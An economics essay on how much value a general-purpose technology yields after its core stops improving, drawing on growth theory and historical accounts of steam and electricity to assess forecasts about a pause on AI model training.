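# How the value of a general-purpose technology grows after its core stops improving

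## Core technologies, their complements and what it means to stop improving

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across much of the economy, improves over time, and prompts inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. All three were slow to raise output, because early users first had to find other equipment, new skills and new ways of working. Economic historians have long tried to work out how much of the eventual gain came from these additions and how much from better engines, motors and chips.

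That historical question now matters in practice because of AI. If companies stopped training stronger models, how much more value could people get from the existing ones, and for how many years?

Ethan Mollick, who co-directs the Generative AI Labs at the Wharton business school, has argued several times that AI would remain disruptive for years even if its development stopped. In *The Present Future* (2024), he expected "years of change" from GPT-4 class models alone. At the end of 2025, he told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that a halt would still leave ten years of disruption. In March 2026, he posted on X that if AI development stopped immediately, the technology would still transform a substantial portion of white-collar work over the next 5 to 10 years, often beyond recognition, as people worked out how to use it in their industries. *The AI Plateau* (2026), a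 machine-written news item from gentic.news, reproduces the post.

These are forecasts about three different sets of models. Nobody has been able to check the first, that the models of 2024 would bring years of change on their own, because stronger models replaced them within months. "Transform" is also vague, since a job can change completely while output per hour barely changes, and Mollick gives no figure for the value.

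### The terms

The three usual criteria for a general-purpose technology come from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, which lowers costs for its users, and makes it easier to invent and produce new goods and processes. The electric motor, which is used in refrigerators, lifts and dentists' drills, meets all three criteria. The zip fastener is nearly as common but has prompted few inventions. A general-purpose technology need not be a machine. The examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), a US government reference page, include the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

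*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) adopts a slightly different definition, which Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed in 1998. Under this definition, a general-purpose technology "initially has much scope for improvement", comes to have many users and many uses, and has many "Hicksian and technological complementarities". Hicksian complementarities, named after the economist John Hicks, work through prices. For example, people buy more headphones when phones get cheaper. Technological complementarities mean that people have to build or redesign other things to get the full benefit, as cars needed paved roads.

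The word "initially" in the 1998 definition means that a technology still qualifies after it stops improving, whereas on a strict reading of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg it no longer does. Crafts gives the literature's usual account of what happens next, which is that the technology's effect on growth fades once its scope runs out. But "scope" here covers both improving the engine and discovering things to do with it, and one can run out before the other.

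When a bakery buys an electric mixer, the motor is the core technology. A complement is anything that makes the core more useful without changing it, such as a dough hook or a recipe written for machine kneading. Co-invention is the work users do to develop their own complements. The bakers, for example, might spend a week on failed batches before they make a dough the machine can handle. The skill they gain will last for years, but it has no physical form and won't appear on a list of the bakery's equipment. Economists call such assets intangible capital.

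*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that general-purpose technologies, including AI, "enable and require" large complementary investments in processes, products, business models and skills. National accounts measure these investments poorly, even when they are worth a lot to the firm. For example, a bakery's week of failed batches is recorded as spending on flour and wages that produced no bread.

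Two measures of productivity recur in the evidence. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked, so four bakers who turn out 200 loaves an hour have a labour productivity of 50. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to labour and capital combined. Nobody observes it directly. Crafts sets out the standard calculation, which takes the growth of output and subtracts the part that growth in inputs can explain:

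$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

*A* is TFP, *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour, while the two *s* terms are the shares of income that go to capital and to labour. Suppose capital's share in the bakery is 30 per cent. The owner buys a second oven, which raises the capital stock by 20 per cent, and the same four bakers now make 212 loaves an hour instead of 200. Labour productivity rises by 6 per cent. The extra capital accounts for all of this rise (0.3 × 20 = 6), so TFP does not change. Economists call the increase in capital per worker capital deepening. Suppose instead that the owner buys nothing and moves the mixer next to the oven, and output rises from 200 loaves an hour to 220. Labour productivity and TFP both rise by 10 per cent.

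So a complement that the bakery buys counts as capital, while one that it works out for itself shows up in TFP, if anywhere. A study that reports only TFP will therefore miss some of the value of complements and include the effects of unrelated improvements.

Shifting the mixer has a level effect. Output per hour rises by 10 per cent once and stays there, but the shift adds nothing to growth the following year. In a single bakery, this is easy to tell from a lasting rise in the growth rate. It is harder to tell across a whole trade. If a thousand identical bakeries shift their mixers at a steady pace of a hundred a year, the trade's statistics will show output per hour growing by about 1 per cent a year for a decade and then levelling off. An economist looking at year five could easily mistake this for a permanent change in the growth rate.

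### Three ways to stand still

"The core stopped improving" can mean that the best available design stopped improving, that the cost of using it stopped falling, or that a particular user kept the same equipment. British steam power shows how much the first two can differ.

Steam engines became much more efficient over the long run. By Crafts' figures, the coal needed for a given amount of power fell from about 30 lb with the Newcomen engines that preceded James Watt's to 12.5 lb with Watt's own, then to 5 lb with high-pressure steam in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 lb in the early twentieth. Engineers in Cornwall were already adopting high pressure between 1800 and 1830 in the tin mines, where coal was very expensive. But the historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that the money cost of steam power in Manchester hardly declined from about 1800 until the late 1830s. Because other prices were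 falling, Crafts estimates that the real cost of steam power in the textile districts rose by about 0.6 per cent a year. High-pressure engines made economic sense in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

A Manchester mill owner in 1820 therefore saw no change in cost while the best design, a few hundred miles away, was improving. For Britain, Crafts assumes no TFP growth in steam power over those thirty years, but allows that the true rate could lie anywhere from −0.6 to 1.2 per cent a year. It is therefore hard to say whether the core had stopped improving, even for one of history's most studied machines.

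Cost can also fall while the design stays the same. A manufacturer may get better at producing the same mixer, or a company may run the same AI model on cheaper chips. Users then take on jobs that were not worth the money before. Part of this gain comes from the cheaper core, though it can look like the discovery of new uses. From here on, "standstill" means a period in which both performance and cost stay roughly constant.

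A user who keeps the same equipment offers a simple but imperfect way to see how value grows when the core stays the same. If a family keeps a laptop for eight years and gets more out of it each year, the gain must come from software and practice, because the machine has not improved. But programmers wrote much of that software for people with newer laptops. If every laptop had stopped improving, they might have produced fewer of these complements, or different ones.

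### Where later gains come from

After a core technology stops improving, its value can keep rising because more people adopt its existing uses, someone invents new complements, or users reorganize their work.

Wider adoption is the easiest mechanism to picture. Another thousand bakeries buy the same mixer and use it the same way, so total value rises while value per user stays the same. This growth ends when everyone who could profit from a mixer has one. Historical adoption curves are hard to use as evidence for this mechanism because improvements to the core often drew in the new users. Crafts cites calculations by the historian Jeremy Atack for the United States, where steam became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most places only in the 1850s, after long declines in its cost. Steam overtook water in total horsepower in the following decade. Much of that spread was presumably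 a response to cheaper steam, and would not have happened if steam engines had stayed at their 1820 cost.

New complements increase the value each user gets from a core technology. Mollick (2026), in *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, describes a small study in which financial professionals did a complex valuation task with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already obsolete. They became more productive, but the chatbot overloaded them with long answers and offers of new topics, which seems to have cancelled some of the gain. Less experienced workers suffered most. Mollick concludes that the interface was the obstacle, and that better interfaces will feel like a leap in capability "even when the models haven't changed". His example is Dispatch, an Anthropic product that lets a user send instructions by phone to a model working on a desktop computer. When he asked it to check whether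 a graph in a presentation was up to date, it eventually replaced the graph with a newer one from a paper he had sent it.

This is only suggestive evidence about a fixed core, because Dispatch ran on much newer models than GPT-4o and Mollick says the models were still changing. An experiment in his 2024 post is more relevant. With a couple of prompts, he had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, watch a video of a construction site and list the safety problems. He expected serious errors in the list, but thought more work on the system would reduce its error rate and cost "even if no new models are released". That claim is about complements alone, though he did not test it.

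Reorganization means changing who does what, in what order and where. It is also a complement in a broad sense, but it deserves separate treatment because it spreads differently. A software company can sell one good interface to a million firms in a week, but each firm has to rearrange its own departments, mostly by trial and error. Mollick said in the Wharton interview that organizations would have to rethink their processes to use AI effectively. The best-known precedent is the electrification of factories, whose owners waited decades for the full benefit.

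Steam engines drove a great deal of spinning and weaving machinery in nineteenth-century Britain, but according to von Tunzelmann, whom Crafts follows here, inventors had first developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power. If he is right, steam did not prompt those inventions, and a steam-powered cotton mill of the early industrial revolution is mostly a case of mill owners adopting another source of power for an existing process.

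### How to judge the evidence

A long delay between a technology's invention and its main economic effect is weak evidence, on its own, that complements were slow to arrive. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on British productivity at about 80 years, and he attributes it largely to the engine itself. Low-pressure engines were not cost-effective in most uses, and getting beyond them took decades of engineering and eventually a theory of heat. Because the engine became several times more efficient during the delay, we can learn little from it about an engine that stays the same.

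Four questions help to sort the historical cases:

- Was the core constant, and was it the design, the cost or the user's own equipment that stayed the same?
- What rose? Output per hour in one plant, national TFP and a company's share price are different things, and a gain in one need not appear in the others.
- By how much did it rise, after allowing for extra capital and labour?
- For how long, and did the gains stop by themselves or did the data run out, or a new core arrive?

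Mollick's forecast assumes that the core technology has stopped improving and gives a time frame of 5 to 10 years. It describes what would rise, and by how much, only as "a substantial portion" of white-collar work.

### What a pause on AI training would freeze

The core of an AI model is its weights, the very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to any input. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change and which no stronger model replaces. A pause on training would produce frozen models, though how completely would depend on how the pause was designed. Engineers could still build cheaper chips, write faster software to run the same weights, and connect the models to more tools and data, and users could keep learning how to use them. Even a strict pause on training would therefore fall short of a full standstill, because the cost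 of using the models would probably keep falling.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause "advanced AI development" temporarily. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets no fixed length for the pause, which would last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. If that took two years, most firms would hardly have begun to reorganize around the models that existed when the pause began.

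The summary does not define "advanced AI development", so it is unclear whether a company could still retrain an existing model for a narrow task. It defines superintelligence to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban might conceivably cover a frozen model if new tools and software raised its performance far enough. The regulator would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, so some models could be less capable after the pause than before it.

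## What economic models predict when the core stands still

After a core technology stops improving, the additional value people could get from it depends partly on how long they would keep building things around it. Theorists usually start from the 1995 paper in which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out their three criteria for a general-purpose technology. The paper also models a firm that makes the core and the many industries that use it.

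### Makers and users

For example, a company might make electric motors that bakeries use in their mixers. The company decides how good to make its motors, and the bakeries decide how much to invest in dough hooks, recipes and training. Here *z* is the quality of the core (the motors), and *T* is the stock of complements (the hooks, recipes and training).

The bakeries' decision is the simpler one. With a given motor, they keep adding complements until the next one would cost more than it brings in. A better motor raises what the next complement brings in, so they go further. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this property innovational complementarity, and the rest of the model hangs on it. If *V* is the value that users get from the core, the condition is

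$$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial z\,\partial T} > 0$$

This expression means that an extra complement is worth more when the core is better, and that an improvement to the core is worth more when users have more complements.

The motor company charges more for a motor than it costs to make, so it profits from a larger market. Bakeries with good recipes and trained staff will buy more motors and pay more for better ones, which gives the company a reason to spend more on research. Better motors then lead the bakeries to add more complements, and the cycle repeats. In the basic version of the model, the cycle eventually stops because further improvements get more expensive for both sides. The company and the bakeries settle at levels of *z* and *T* where neither would gain by changing its own level alone.

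Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mainly wanted to explain why those levels of investment would be too low. The motor company collects only part of the value its research creates. A bakery that invests in complements helps pay for better motors, but it has no reason to count the benefit to dentists and lift makers, who also use motors. Both sides therefore invest less than would be best for everyone together, and both invest more slowly when they cannot forecast what the other will do.

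If the motor company stops improving its motors, half of the loop disappears. The bakeries keep adding complements for a while because they had not yet built everything worth building, but each addition is worth a little less than the one before, until the next one doesn't cover its cost. The whole gain is therefore a level effect. We can't determine from the theory alone how large the gain is or how many years it takes.

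### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how the pieces interact. Let the value of a core to its users be

$$V = 2\sqrt{zT}$$

with *z* = 100 and *T* = 25, so that *V* = 100. Suppose one more unit of complements costs 1. At the margin it adds √(*z*/*T*) to value, which is 2 at the start, so building is well worth it. It stops being worth it when *T* reaches 100, because an extra unit then adds only 1. The ceiling on *V* is therefore 200. Users can't build everything at once, so suppose that each year they close a tenth of the gap between *T* and *z*.

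With the core fixed, *V* is about 172 after 10 years and 191 after 20. Its annual growth slows from 14 per cent in the first year to 2 per cent in the tenth and 0.6 per cent in the twentieth.

If *z* instead grows by 10 per cent a year, and each year users close a tenth of the gap that remained at the start of that year, *V* is about 354 after 10 years. The table also includes a case in which the core improves but nobody builds more complements.

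| Year | Core fixed, complements grow | Core grows, complements fixed | Both grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 149 | 127 | 206 |
| 10 | 172 | 161 | 354 |
| 20 | 191 | 259 | 947 |

Over the first ten years, complements alone add 72 and a better core alone adds 61. Together they add 254, nearly twice the sum of their separate contributions. There is no neutral way to divide the extra 121 between them, since neither would have produced it alone.

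This makes it hard to estimate the effect of a standstill from the historical record. Suppose an economic historian could measure *z* and *T* perfectly in the case where both grow. Complements rise from 25 to about 121 in ten years, and the historian would correctly conclude that this multiplied the value of the core by 2.2. With the core fixed, ten years of building complements multiplies it by only 1.72. The difference comes from complements that users built because the core was improving. If real technologies behave at all like this, the measured contribution of complements to steam, electricity or computing overstates what complements would have contributed if the core had stood still.

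### How firm is the ceiling?

Building faster brings *V* close to its ceiling of 200 sooner, but doesn't raise the ceiling. If users closed a fifth of the gap each year instead of a tenth, *V* would reach about 192 after 10 years rather than 20.

*V* has less room to grow if users had already built many complements when the core stopped improving. With 64 units of complements, *V* would start at 160 and could rise by only another quarter, while with 4 units it would start at 40 and could rise fivefold. A forecast for a real technology therefore depends on how much of the worthwhile building people have already done, which nobody can observe directly.

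The ceiling also depends on the cost of complements. If a unit of *T* cost 0.5 instead of 1, users would build until *T* reached 400, and the ceiling on *V* would double to 400 with the same core. If progress elsewhere in the economy kept lowering that cost by 3 per cent a year, the ceiling would rise by about 3 per cent a year for as long as the decline lasted. A motor that never changed could keep gaining value from cheaper steel or better-educated workers.

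In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) say that an ordinary innovation raises productivity growth while it spreads, but the effect fades once the market is saturated. General-purpose technologies are one of two exceptions they name, because improvements to the core keep renewing the cycle of adoption and further invention. Their reasoning implies that if the core stops improving, the effect of a general-purpose technology should eventually fade too, though the technology may have many more uses to work through first.

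Their second exception is the "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper or more productive by improving observation, analysis, communication or organization. Biologists, for example, could have gone on making discoveries with the same microscope for a long time. Baily and colleagues hold that such inventions raise productivity growth for a sustained period, and they see suggestive evidence that generative AI belongs in both categories.

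The invented example is a reason for some caution here, because a single fall in the cost of complements, from 1 to 0.5, raises the ceiling but does not remove it. A fixed research tool can raise growth permanently only if the supply of worthwhile discoveries does not run down as researchers make them. That could be true of some fields and not others. Biologists did reach the limits of the light microscope, which cannot show most viruses however skilled the user.

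Another assumption is that each complement is worth less than the last. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey criticize early models for treating all the components that work with a core as substitutes for one another. They point out that the assembly line, just-in-time inventories and robot-operated assembly lines complemented each other, while the vacuum cleaner and the electric washing machine were more or less independent. When complements strengthen each other, a new one can raise the return to the next, and the value of an unchanged core can keep growing for longer than the square root in the example implies.

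At the extreme, users might recombine complements without limit. Ten complements can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of complements. Suppose this let *T* grow by 5 per cent a year for ever. With *z* still at 100, *V* would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year with no ceiling, and would pass 200 after about 28 years.

After 20 years, value would have reached only 163 in the version without a ceiling, compared with 191 in the version with one. Two decades of steadily rising value would not show that the gains were unlimited, and fast early growth might even suggest the wrong conclusion. It would be more useful to check whether growth was slowing.

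Recombination may not be unlimited. Most pairs are useless, and finding the useful ones takes time. The core also imposes limits, since no combination of dough hooks and recipes will let a mixer's small motor deliver more power than it was built for. But these limits depend on the particular technology, and the general theory doesn't determine where they lie.

### Sowing and reaping

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model explains why the two sides encourage each other, but it explains little about what happens when one core replaces another. Helpman and Trajtenberg modeled that replacement in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, new generations of the core arrive one after another, and each needs its own set of compatible components before anyone can use it profitably.

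When a new core arrives, factories keep using the old one because almost nothing works with the new one yet. Some workers leave production to develop the missing components, so output and productivity grow slowly or even fall during this sowing phase. Once enough components exist, producers switch to the new core and growth speeds up. This reaping phase lasts until the next core arrives and the cycle starts again. Helpman and Trajtenberg could not work out algebraically how the cycle responds to every change in their assumptions, so they simulated it over a wide range of values and analysed the results statistically. They tentatively suggested that the history of electrification, and perhaps of computers, fits the pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later offered a different explanation for the slow start, attributing part of it to measurement error.

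A stripped-down version of the model, familiar from surveys of growth theory, makes the role of the next core clear. A single component is enough to put a new core to use. Researchers look for it during the sowing phase, and when they find it they all return to production. If each core multiplies output by γ, average growth over many cycles is

$$g = \frac{\ln \gamma}{D_{\text{sow}} + D_{\text{reap}}}$$

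where the two *D* terms are the average lengths of the phases in years. Say each core raises output by half, sowing takes 10 years, and the next core turns up after 20 years of reaping. Growth then averages about 1.4 per cent a year. If no further core ever turns up, the reaping phase has no end and average growth drifts towards zero. Output does not fall back, however. People keep the 50 per cent gain.

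In Helpman and Trajtenberg's fuller version, the period of gains lasts longer because firms keep developing components after producers have switched. The components compete for the same customers, so each new one earns less than the last, and development gradually stops unless a new core restarts it. The gains therefore still reach a ceiling, as before.

In these models, a standstill has a temporary advantage. A new core lowers output at first because it moves people out of production and into work that raises output only later. Without a new core, those people stay in production and the drop doesn't happen. An economy at a standstill could therefore produce more for some years than one that had just received a better technology, though it would eventually fall behind.

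Growth can also last longer when industries adopt the technology at different times. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models a core that spreads gradually through different industries, and uses the early spread of the transistor to study which adopt first and which lag. Each industry goes through its own sowing and reaping, so the economy has a series of small cycles. After the last industry has adopted, all of them resume research in what Helpman and Trajtenberg call a "second wave", and sustained growth follows for a time. The second wave is relevant to a standstill because it comes from what users do after adoption is complete, so in this model a technology still adds to growth after every industry has adopted it.

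Bekar and colleagues argue that the early theorists built their models to produce the slump and the surge, and that this pattern depends largely on some unrealistic assumptions. For example, the models assume that only one core is in use at a time, so the whole economy moves with it. In reality, several overlap. Bekar and colleagues show that in later models, a general-purpose technology can renew growth without either a slump or a surge.

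That criticism weakens the prediction of a ceiling less, because a ceiling doesn't depend on a slump. But it changes what a standstill in one technology would mean for the economy. If electricity stopped improving while computers and biotechnology kept improving, national growth might barely slow, and the new technologies would also provide new complements to electricity.

New cores do not guarantee growth either. Bekar and colleagues describe a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg in which several cores can coexist and some fail because too few supporting components appear. Each successful core raises output less than the one before, so long-run growth approaches zero even as new cores arrive. Bekar and colleagues consider these shrinking effects contrary to the facts. But the model is a useful check on the assumption that a standstill must be compared with rapid growth, because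 the loss from stopping depends on how good the next core would have been.

### Waiting for something better

In the early models, everyone recognizes a new general-purpose technology on arrival and can predict its value over its whole lifetime. Actual buyers have to guess, and their guesses affect what they build. The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in his 1976 essay *On technological expectations* that economists had neglected how expected future innovation affects whether firms adopt what is already for sale. A firm may be sensible to turn down a profitable machine if it expects a much better one next year, though its choice looks irrational if we assume that machines will stay as they are.

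Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled how firms decide whether to adopt the best current technology when they expect it to improve. Weiss then tested the predictions and found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument that such expectations can delay adoption. A government that pays machine makers to innovate faster may therefore cause their customers to put off buying. But the evidence comes from firms that expected improvements, so it doesn't show what they would do if improvement stopped.

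If we ignore discounting (counting later earnings for less), a complement that costs 100 and earns 30 a year breaks even after three years and four months. Its owner loses 10 if a new core makes it obsolete after three years, but makes 200 if the core stands still for ten. Anyone who expects a new core before the break-even point should wait to build, and a standstill would lead to all the building that people had put off for this reason.

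A standstill can also have the opposite effect, discouraging investment in complements, through Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's loop. Suppose the complement keeps working with the core as it improves, and its earnings of 30 a year grow by 10 per cent annually. Over ten years it earns about 478, which a standstill would cut to 300. The investment is still profitable, but less promising ones may not be. A complement that costs 100 and earns 8 a year loses 20 over ten years with a fixed core. If its earnings grew by 10 per cent a year, it would bring in about 127, and somebody would build it. Video game studios have often counted on such improvement, starting on games that would run properly only on the machines they expected customers to own by the release date.

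Whether a standstill encourages or discourages the building of complements depends largely on whether they remain useful when the core is replaced. Factory wiring can often serve a better motor, and an accountant who has learned to organize a spreadsheet keeps that skill when the computer is replaced. A spare part made for one model of engine is usually worthless with the next. Helpman and Trajtenberg assume that every core needs a new set of components, so in their model all complements are like the spare part, and the fear of obsolescence is strongest for complements of this kind. Most real technologies have both kinds, and I know of no general reason why the encouraging and discouraging effects of a standstill should cancel out.

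Beliefs about how long the standstill will last matter as much as its actual length. If everyone knows that a better core will arrive in three years, the complement that costs 100 and earns 30 a year still loses 10, so nobody builds it. If a ten-year standstill were announced, firms would build such complements at first but stop after six years and eight months, because too little time would then remain for a new one to earn back its cost.

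When the end date is uncertain, as it might well be for a pause on AI training, building a complement is a bet on how long the standstill will last. Suppose that at the end of each year there is a one in three chance that a better core arrives and makes the complement useless. The complement will last three years on average, and its owner can expect to lose 10. If the chance is one in five, it will last five years on average, and the owner can expect to make 50. Two ten-year standstills could therefore lead people to build very different amounts, because in one of them people kept expecting a better core to arrive soon.

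People also choose to build different things when they expect the standstill to end. They have good reason to avoid anything tied closely to the present core and to prefer complements that will still be useful with a later one, such as staff training or well-organized records. They may even build for the core they expect next, as the game studios did. If they believe the standstill is permanent, they can safely fit everything to the present core, but they have no reason to build anything that would be profitable only with a better one.

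## National growth accounts for steam, electricity and computers

Economists have used national growth accounts to estimate how much steam added to growth in Britain, and how much electricity and computers added in the United States. But these accounts measure the spread and improvement of a core technology much better than the value of what people build around it.

### What the accounts count

A basic growth account divides growth in labour productivity between capital deepening and TFP. To isolate steam, Crafts takes only the steam engines from the first part and only the supply of steam power from the second:

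$$\text{steam's contribution} = s_S\, g_{K_S/L} + w_S\, g_{A_S}$$

Each *g* is an annual growth rate. *K_S/L* is steam horsepower per worker, and *s_S* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines. *A_S* is TFP in supplying steam power, and *w_S* is the size of that activity relative to GDP.

From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year and engines' share of national income was about 2.2 per cent, so capital deepening added about 0.09 percentage points a year (0.022 × 3.9). Crafts calculates the second term from the fall in the cost of steam power. In 1900 prices, a horsepower cost its user £7.9 a year in 1870, counting coal, labour, interest and depreciation, and £4.0 in 1910. Britain had 9.659 million steam horsepower in 1910, so a saving of £3.9 on each came to £37.67 million, or 1.84 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is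 about 0.05 points a year, which brings the total to 0.14.

This method overstates the saving, because many owners would not have bought their engines at the 1870 cost. The same fall in cost would have saved only about £6.5 million on the 1.668 million horsepower in use in 1870.

The calculation leaves out most complements. Those that users buy mostly count as other capital, and those that users develop themselves count as TFP in the users' industries. Economists call such a TFP gain a spillover if the technology made it possible but the technology's seller earns nothing from it. Crafts does not estimate spillovers for steam.

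The accounts also leave out what people would have done without the technology. A mill owner without a steam engine might have used a water wheel. Von Tunzelmann estimated that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine, a figure cited in Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

### Steam's late peak

The table gives steam's contribution to the growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points a year.

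| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The peak of 0.38 points came about a century after Watt's patent of 1769, and railways supplied two-thirds of it. It is poor evidence about a technology whose core has stopped improving, because high-pressure engines were spreading through industry at the time and the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £13.4 to £8.0 between 1850 and 1870.

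Railways are the one large complement that Crafts counts in full, since they could not have run without steam. They show how a level effect stops adding to growth while the economy keeps the benefit. Railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 per cent a year from 1830 to 1850, while companies were laying the main routes, and by 0.4 per cent a year after 1870. The contribution of this capital deepening to growth fell from 0.14 percentage points a year to 0.01.

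People also kept finding more use for the rail network. Trains covered about 200 million miles a year in the mid-1870s and a little over 400 million by 1910. Engines, track, brakes and signals all improved in those years, and better signals let companies run more trains on the same line, so the increase may be only partly due to the growing value of what was already built.

Steam's contribution may have held steady from 1830 to 1910 rather than dropping after 1870. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) revises the figures to 0.30 percentage points a year for 1830–70 and 0.31 for 1870–1910. The revision does not change the tiny contribution before 1830.

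### Thirty years at the same price

Steam between 1800 and 1830 is the closest example in these accounts of a technology whose core had stopped improving. Steam power cost a Lancashire textile mill £20.4 per horsepower a year in both years. Over the same period, installed steam power in Britain rose from 35,000 to 160,000 horsepower, and steam's share of the country's power from steam, water and wind rose from about a fifth to nearly half.

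Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year in 1800–30, close to the 4.2 per cent of 1830–50, when the cost of steam power fell by a third. Growth stayed between 3.9 and 5.2 per cent a year in every period from 1760 to 1910, whether or not steam was getting cheaper. Steam evidently didn't need falling costs to spread quickly, at least while it was still rare. But growth of 4 per cent a year is easier from a small base. Owners added 125,000 horsepower in 1800–30 and more than twice as much in 1830–50, although a change in how engineers rated engines makes the comparison inexact.

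The economy gained very little from steam engines over these thirty years. Income from them was about 0.4 per cent of national income, so capital deepening raised labour productivity by less than 0.02 per cent a year, or about half a per cent in total. By Crafts and Woltjer's figures, British labour productivity grew by only about 0.3 per cent a year in this period, and steam accounted for about a twentieth of that.

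The progress in Cornwall means that the core had not entirely stopped improving, but this barely changes the result. Crafts and Woltjer put the weight of steam engines in the economy at 1.7 per cent in 1830, so even TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year in steam power, the top of Crafts's range, would add only 0.02 percentage points to annual growth.

Spillovers are a much larger source of uncertainty. Cotton, wool and iron were among the heaviest users of steam, and Crafts cites the historian Knick Harley's estimate that TFP growth in these three industries added 0.22 percentage points a year to British growth between 1780 and 1860. If steam had caused all of it, and the average held for 1800–30, steam's total contribution would be more than ten times its measured contribution. Steam surely caused only part of it, since the main textile machines did not originate with steam. Von Tunzelmann thought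 that any important effect of steam on textile technology came late, between 1847 and 1860.

The main lesson of these thirty years is that people may keep adopting a technology for decades while its cost stays constant. We can't tell when adoption would have stopped, because better engines reached the textile mills in the 1840s. We also can't tell from national totals whether a mill that bought its engine in 1800 was getting more out of it by 1830.

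### Electricity and its spillovers

Economists have tried to estimate spillovers for electricity, so its growth accounts come closer to measuring complements. In 2001, Crafts estimated that electricity contributed 0.56 percentage points a year to US growth in 1899–1929, and 0.98 in the 1920s alone. Spillovers made up about 0.7 points of the 1920s figure.

The spillover estimate came from the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright. They compared manufacturing industries and found that TFP growth accelerated most where factories had gone furthest in giving each machine its own electric motor, which allowed owners to redesign their buildings. The relationship implied an extra 2.4 percentage points of TFP growth a year in manufacturing. Crafts scaled this down by manufacturing's share of the economy and assumed there were no spillovers elsewhere.

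Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, repeated the exercise with more industries and accounted better for workers' education. They found spillovers of only 0.16 percentage points a year in the 1920s, and could not detect any from electric motors in the 1930s. The older estimate implies that spillovers raised output by about 7 per cent over a decade, while the newer one implies less than 2 per cent.

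The newer estimate uses better data, but both estimates depend on the same kind of correlation. An industry with rising sales might build new plants, fit them with motors, and become more productive for reasons unrelated to the motors. Both estimates of the spillovers would then be too high.

The core technology was also changing in the 1920s. TFP in making electrical machinery grew by 3.1 per cent a year, after a decade of no growth. TFP in electric utilities grew by 2.3 per cent a year, down from 7.6 per cent in the 1910s. So manufacturers made their largest gains while electricity supply was improving relatively slowly, which is at least consistent with a delayed payoff from earlier improvements.

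Electric motors do not seem to have raised productivity by themselves, since the gains varied widely between countries. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

That result is evidence against theories in which a general-purpose technology reliably brings a surge in productivity. It is weaker evidence against the idea that complements matter, because countries with similar motors could have differed in how well they used them. Bakker and colleagues describe a gap of this kind, in which output per hour in German manufacturing fell from 60 per cent of the American level in 1909 to 45 per cent in 1936, even though manufacturers in many industries used similar techniques and a similar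 mix of capital and labour in both countries. Inefficient production explained slightly more than half of the gap in 1936. But they attribute American efficiency largely to competition, research and an educated workforce, which are too broad to count as complements to the electric motor.

### Supermarkets and the problem of credit

Perhaps all of these technologies mattered less than their reputations suggest. The economist Robert Gordon attributes rapid American growth in the mid-twentieth century to a few "great inventions": electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals and pharmaceuticals, and new forms of communication and entertainment. Bakker and colleagues tested this by estimating TFP growth in 38 industries between 1899 and 1941. The industries linked to the great inventions accounted for 38 per cent of the total. Wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming contributed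 the most, partly because they were so large.

The 38 per cent includes wholesale and retail trade, because Gordon reasoned that supermarkets grew out of the car. Counting trade as a separate source of growth lowers the great inventions' share to 21 per cent. If we instead add an estimate of spillovers to the original 38 per cent, the share rises to about half in the 1920s and 56 per cent in the 1930s.

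The data can't show which figure is right, because that depends on how much credit the car deserves for the supermarket. Someone had to invent the supermarket, but it would have drawn far fewer customers if nobody could drive there. The same problem arises in any model where the core and its complements raise each other's value. The estimates of Bakker and colleagues do show that growth was broad, since electricity accounted for only about 14 per cent of TFP growth in the 1920s, even with spillovers.

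### Growth without much new capital

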